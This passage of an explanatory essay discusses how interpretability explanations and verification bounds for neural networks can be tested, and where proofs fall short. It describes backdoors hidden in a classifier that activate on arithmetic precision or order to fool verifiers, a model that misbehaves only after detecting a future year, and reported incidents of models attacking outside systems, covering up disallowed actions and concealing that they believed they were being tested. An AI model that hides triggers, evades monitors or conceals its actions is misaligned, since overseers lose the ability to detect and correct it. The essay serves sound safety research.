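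For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant methods a better chance (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). On these networks, the contestant 504aldo found that estimates computed from the weights did about 200 times better than sampling on a score that combines error with computation (*Everything we tried*, 2026).

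Trained networks are much harder, because training can make some of the dropped terms important. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes three tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
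| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Nothing yet matches sampling |

The smallest network multiplies its two inputs by weights that should be equal, then compares the results. For some inputs, the weights differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network gets the order wrong when the two numbers are almost the same. The claim that it always answers correctly is therefore false, and no verifier could prove it. But a short calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate with similar accuracy.

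For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what several neurons do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. The researchers could not turn these approximate descriptions into a good estimate of accuracy, partly because they had no way to deal with the descriptions' errors. Accumulating errors therefore remain a problem even without worst-case guarantees. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on such networks as surprisingly difficult.

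Nobody can yet make useful average-case estimates from a large language model's weights. Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, gives the example of predicting from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve simple mathematics problems. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The larger doubt is whether finding an explanation takes much more work than training the network did.

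### What a random sample can guarantee

Statistical testing falls between proofs and heuristic estimates. It gives a rigorous bound on how often a network fails on a given distribution, without assuming anything about how the network works. The bound does not identify which inputs fail.

If a network fails with probability p, the probability that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, testers need enough passes to make this probability at most 5% when p is one in a million:

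(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million

This is the calculation behind the limit of 3/N that Palumbo and colleagues used to check their axioms. It gets more demanding in several ways:

| Goal | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below one in a million, 95% confidence, no failures seen | 3.0 million |
| The same with 99% confidence | 4.6 million |
| The same with 95% confidence and one failure seen | 4.7 million |
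| Measure a rate of one in a million to within about 10% | 100 million |
| Rate below one in a billion, 95% confidence, no failures seen | 3.0 billion |

Running three million tests may be practical for a small classifier but difficult for a system whose tasks take hours. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 100 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

The guarantee can still hold in a weaker form after a limited change in the inputs. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as it was during testing, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of c. When c is 100, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. But if users send inputs that could not appear in the tests, no such c exists. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Any number of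 tests on ordinary present-day inputs might fail to trigger the change in behavior.

### Attackers and averages

Worst-case bounds are most valuable when an attacker chooses the input. A filter that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.7% chance of passing three million random tests, but an attacker who finds a single failure can use it repeatedly. Only a bound that covers every input in the region rules out such a failure.

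An attacker can exploit a heuristic estimate by searching for inputs on which its errors add up instead of cancelling out. Training or a malicious developer may also have selected weights that create the correlations the estimate ignores. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list both cases as open problems. They think an estimator would probably need information about how the weights were selected.

The Alignment Research Center outlines a scheme that accounts for attackers by including them in the input distribution. Developers would train a generator to produce inputs that cause catastrophes, while training the model to avoid those catastrophes. A good estimator would measure the remaining risk even if catastrophes were too rare to sample. This could protect against attackers who resemble the generator, but it would not cover every possible input.

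A worst-case bound is often the wrong tool for questions about average performance. For almost any language model, someone can write a text whose next words it predicts terribly, so even the exact worst-case error is little guide to the model's average error on ordinary text. The same applies to choosing between two models, or to asking how much of a model's usual behavior a circuit accounts for.

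Averages can also have sound bounds, such as those Gross and colleagues proved for accuracy, but proving them still requires assuming worst-case behavior in the parts of the network that nobody can explain. Limiting a claim to the average does not remove this requirement unless researchers also accept an estimate of how those parts typically behave.

### What a loose bound can reveal

Supporters of proof can reply that even a loose bound helps researchers find the gaps in their understanding. In the 48-layer example, the bound of 4.8 is a sum of one term per layer, so if a single layer contributed 3, researchers would know where to look first. Failed proofs have already helped in this way with the networks trained to combine permutations.

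An accurate estimate can hide errors in an explanation because the errors may cancel. If an explanation overstates one mechanism's contribution by 2 and understates another's by 2, the estimated total is exactly right. A sound bound has to allow for both errors, so it stays loose until someone fixes them or proves that they cancel.

This reply works less well when the unexplained part is noise. A bound may be loose because researchers have missed a mechanism, or because they cannot prove that many small, unrelated errors never add up in the same direction, in which case there may be nothing left to discover. Replacing the unexplained part with random numbers, as Gross and colleagues did, helps distinguish these cases but does not tighten the bound.

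The Alignment Research Center measures understanding with surprise accounting, which does not assume the worst about errors. It counts the bits of coincidence an explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's performance given that explanation. For the 10-parameter network, the center counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. The total is 40 bits, and training plausibly applied about that much selection to the weights, so the center considers the network fully understood.

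An explanation that consists only of checking every case scores badly on this measure for deeper networks, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with depth while the weights contain only a limited number of bits. The center believes it more or less fully understands some of these networks, the largest of which has 32 parameters.

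## What a sound bound leaves unproved

Even if verifiers became fast and precise enough to prove a small δ for an explanation of a large language model, the proof would hold only for the specified region, property and arithmetic. It would not establish whether the explanation's words describe what the model does, or whether a quite different explanation would pass the same test.

### Choosing the region and the property

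Users send a language model words, but most verifiers work with continuous regions of embeddings. A small box around a sentence's embedding, like most of those Zhang and colleagues used, contains no other sentence. A box wide enough to hold paraphrases also contains points that no text produces, and a proof may fail at such a point even if the model handles every real sentence correctly.

An analyst can instead list the permitted changes to a text. With five interchangeable choices for each of eight words, a sentence has 5⁸ = 390,625 versions, and a computer can run them all. With 20 such words there are about 95 trillion, so the analyst needs a bound again, for instance over the convex hulls that Ladner and Althoff propose. The list is then part of the claim, because the proof covers only the listed changes and not, for example, misspellings or text in another language.

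A verifier also needs the property written as a formula over the network's outputs. This is easy for "the advice is 'clear of conflict'", which means that one particular output has the best score. Nobody has such a formula for "the answer is harmful", partly because harm depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Developers could substitute a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers and prove that its score stays low throughout the region, but this would only prove something about the classifier. If the classifier misses 2% of harmful answers, all of the model's answers in the region could belong to that 2%, and the proof would still be valid.

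Some useful claims don't require a definition of harm because they compare two systems. A difference network needs only a model and an explanation, and an engineer who repairs a fault can ask for a bound on how much the repair changes the model's other outputs. A person still has to judge whether the mechanism in the explanation is harmful.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In double precision, for example, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are spaced 2 apart. Take the sum

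1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

Adding from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2. If the computer instead starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time, rounding removes each of them and the result is 0. An interval analysis that works from left to right returns [2, 2], which is correct for real numbers but wrong for a graphics processor that adds in the other order.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a bound theoretically sound if it holds for the result in real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if it holds for the deployed program's result. The paper proves that interval arithmetic can miss a possible output whenever the hardware may add numbers in any order. CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ can miss outputs in the same way. On parallel hardware, the order of addition may change from one run to the next.

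To show that an attacker could exploit this, they hid backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each backdoor responds to the precision or the order of the arithmetic instead of to the image. The classifier got 98.11% of test images right with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. On one setup, processing images singly instead of ten at a time was enough to activate a backdoor. The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations:

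| What activates the backdoor | Where it became active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | At the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is more worrying in practice. The order backdoors that more verifiers missed were active in fewer environments, although an attacker who knew the target hardware might do better.

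Two attacks from 2021 were narrower. Dániel Zombori and others exploited numerical errors in the optimization solvers that some verifiers use, so their attack does not work against pure bound propagation. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Networks that were not built to fool a verifier can also be vulnerable. Szász and colleagues cite 2025 work in which reordering operations alone produced adversarial inputs.

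Bound propagation is practically sound if developers fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and if it follows exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules as the network. Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary, and expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the hardware.

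A standard result from numerical analysis suggests a cruder approach. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. In the example this gives 3 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 6, so the output lies in [−4, 8], which does contain 0. For 1,000 terms no larger than 1, the allowance is about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision but 0.06 in single precision, before later layers magnify it. A verifier that added such allowances everywhere would buy practical soundness with looser bounds.

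### Labels

Suppose a verifier proves that the activation of feature 4,217 of a sparse autoencoder stays above 0.5 throughout a region, and a researcher has labeled this feature "growing pathogens". The proof doesn't show that the label is correct. It refers to the feature only by number, so it would remain valid if the label were changed to "laboratory equipment". Researchers often choose labels by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most, and labels chosen this way are guesses based on a sample.

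To prove the label, someone would have to show that the feature exceeds 0.5 exactly when the text is about growing pathogens. A verifier cannot check this because "about growing pathogens", like "harmful", has no precise definition. Labels about form are easier to check. For example, "positive after a double quote mark, negative after a single one" is precise enough that a solver could in principle test it on every text up to a given length. The labels that matter most for safety tend to lack this precision.

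### Why soundness needs a demand for simplicity

A model is a perfect explanation of itself by the standard of a difference network, because the two outputs always agree and δ is 0 on every region. But we learn nothing from that explanation, so a standard for explanations must require simplicity as well as a sound bound.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi look to the philosophy of science for such further demands in *Evaluating Explanations*. They call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. Simplicity is one, but they distinguish three ways to measure it:

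- Parsimony counts the things that an explanation mentions.
- Conciseness is the length of its description in bits.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. If a 64-by-64 table is used to explain an attention head, the explanation has one part but contains 4,096 numbers. A rule with two parts and one number in each is less parsimonious but far more concise. If the table's entries were the first 4,096 digits of π, writing them out would still take 4,096 numbers, but a few lines of code could generate them.

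Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that make risky predictions. They call this precision and measure it by the expected logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the data. Precision is close to the tightness of a bound. If an explanation spreads its probability evenly over an interval, making the interval eight times wider lowers its precision by log₂ 8 = 3 bits per observation. A vacuous bound fails their requirement that an explanation be falsifiable, since no observation could contradict it.

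Another virtue of an explanation is co-explanation, which means connecting observations. Suppose two outputs can each take eight values but are always equal. Predicting them separately gives the correct pair a probability of 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. An explanation that includes the equality gives it 1/8, a gain of 3 bits. A zonotope can provide this gain because it can represent the equality, while interval bounds cannot because they limit each output separately.

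The most useful virtue for excluding trivial explanations may be that a good one is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score for an explanation E,

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call E hard to vary if no small change raises the score. Suppose a researcher rescues a failing explanation by adding an exception. If the exception takes 15 bits to state and improves the first term by 5 bits, the score falls by 10. Copying a model fares much worse if its weights have no shorter description. For GPT-2, at 16 bits for each of its 124 million weights, the copy costs about two billion bits.

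By these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider Gross and colleagues' compact proofs approach promising. They find that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity, links between separate observations, and general laws about networks. A short proof may still rest on a description that people find hard to follow. Meeting these criteria is evidence that an explanation is true, but a simple explanation can be false.

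### Several explanations can pass the same test

Consider a network that computes the exclusive or of two bits:

h = x₁ + 2x₂

a = ReLU(h), b = ReLU(h − 1), c = ReLU(h − 2)

y = a − b − c

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might read a > 0 as "at least one bit is 1" and c > 0 as "both bits are 1". The output is then 1 when the first condition holds and the second does not. Another might read a = 1 as "only x₁ is 1" and b = 1 as "only x₂ is 1". The output is then 1 when either condition holds. Both readings are right at every step on all four inputs, so a proof that covers every input supports both.

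In this case, patching shows that both readings are wrong. If the input is (0, 1) and we replace a with its value on (1, 0), both readings predict an output of 1, but the network returns 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

Interventions do not always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, including one that computed exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons. Starting from the network, they found many circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. Starting from candidate algorithms, they found more than one with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fitted equally well. A tighter bound would not have helped to choose between the perfect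 circuits, because their error was already zero.

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing, for example at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behavior to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so their explanations conflict and cannot be reconciled this way.

The conflict matters less for prediction. If two explanations stay within δ of the model throughout a region, they are within 2δ of each other there, and either can be used to predict the output. They may still differ on which neurons to edit to change a behavior. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that predict or control a model well, adopt stricter criteria, or require several complementary tests. Bounds can also help researchers choose between explanations that are not all perfect, as they did for the networks that combine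 permutations.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The map chosen between the network's activations and the explanation's symbols strongly affects what a test can show. In the exclusive-or network, *a* has a different value for each input, so if any map is allowed, any function of the input can be read from *a* alone.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind for causal abstraction. In the version that they study, a reversible function called an alignment map turns each layer's activations into a new list of variables. The researcher swaps some of these variables between inputs, then converts the list back into activations. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function and make five assumptions:

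1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
2. No layer has the same activations for two different inputs.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly on every intervention that uses values from real inputs. The map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input, stores whatever the algorithm would store, and picks activations that lead to the required answer. The second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, but the proof ignores floating-point rounding. The third may fail for some networks.

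Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and some worked even where the fifth assumption fails. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them. On a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors match, accuracy exceeded 80% for an untrained network.

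The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the matching task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because even the most flexible map was too small. Simpler maps became more accurate as the models learned. For the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training. The map's complexity therefore provides information that the accuracy score omits.

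Soundness alone does not make an explanation informative if the analyst may choose any concretization map. Take any network and any step-by-step algorithm. Define γᵢ(s) as the set of activations the network reaches after i steps on the inputs for which the algorithm has reached symbol s after i steps. If the algorithm's next step takes s to s′, the network's next step takes everything in γᵢ(s) into γᵢ₊₁(s′) by definition. Every step is therefore sound, and the final answer is also right if the network solves the task. But the proof explains nothing, because in general we can describe these sets only by running the network and the algorithm on every input.

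To prevent this, the analyst has to restrict the maps before starting, for example to intervals or zonotopes, and count the map's description as part of the explanation. A fixed abstract domain already imposes such a restriction. But a correct explanation may then fail if the network encodes a variable in a shape that the chosen family cannot describe. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

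### Features that the explanation lacks

A replacement network can stay close to a model and still lack the one feature an auditor needs. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*), Bushnaq (2024) warned that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features while the model's prediction error rose by only a small fraction of a unit. Autoencoders have improved since then, but the average error can still be small when a rare feature is missing.

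A worst-case bound on the activations only partly rules out missed features. Ladner and Althoff's δ limits the error in each coordinate separately, and GPT-2 has 768 of them. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the autoencoder can miss a feature of length up to √768 × δ, or about 28δ, without the error in any coordinate exceeding δ. A feature for a rare topic may also be zero throughout a region built from ordinary sentences, in which case δ would be the same whether or not the autoencoder included it.

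A bound on the model's final logits would be more informative. If replacing the activations changes no logit by more than a small δ anywhere in the region, the missing features cannot matter much to the answers there, though they may matter outside it.

Another possibility is to explain the model's own neurons instead of a replacement network, which could miss part of what the model computes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, looked interpretable, but Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% do after ordinary improvements to the architecture. The essay extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though it presents the overall view as a working hypothesis. If that view is right,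 coverage becomes a smaller problem, but each neuron still needs a correct label.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how they interact. By December 2026, it had shifted towards work that could affect safety within about 18 months, much as Google DeepMind's team had done a year earlier. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and gives several practical reasons for the change.

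Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that only read text may therefore miss more. The team also has to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems or trying to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

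Tools that turn activations into text have become central to this work. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A soundness standard could do different things for different tools.

The simplest case is a linear readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one in *Circuits Updates*, the J++ lens, which shows which concepts a model represents at a given layer. Its predecessor averaged the model's gradients over many text positions, some of them very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. The result is still one linear map per layer, so Somani's robustness radius formula would give the amount the activations can change before another concept overtakes the leading one. This would prove that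 the readout is stable, but not that the model uses the concept.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One writes a whole description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

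The two copies resemble an abstraction map and a concretization map. Let R(T) be the vector rebuilt from a text T, and let T stand for every activation vector within δ of R(T):

γ(T) = {h : ‖h − R(T)‖ ≤ δ}

For a single activation, a computer can measure the distance to R(T) directly. A verifier could then try to prove that the rest of the model gives the same answer from every point in γ(T). Such a proof would show that the text contains enough information to determine the answer. Verifiers cannot yet do this for a model of that size, but the goal is well defined.

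Even such a proof would not show that a person understands the text correctly. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector and does not explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions. The two copies might therefore come to use a phrase in a way that reconstructs the vector well but misleads a human reader, without changing γ(T). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging experimental evidence but does not prove that people will understand them correctly.

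Researchers investigating a past incident can rerun the model on the known input with some activations changed, so they may need a bound only to show that a repair also works on other inputs.
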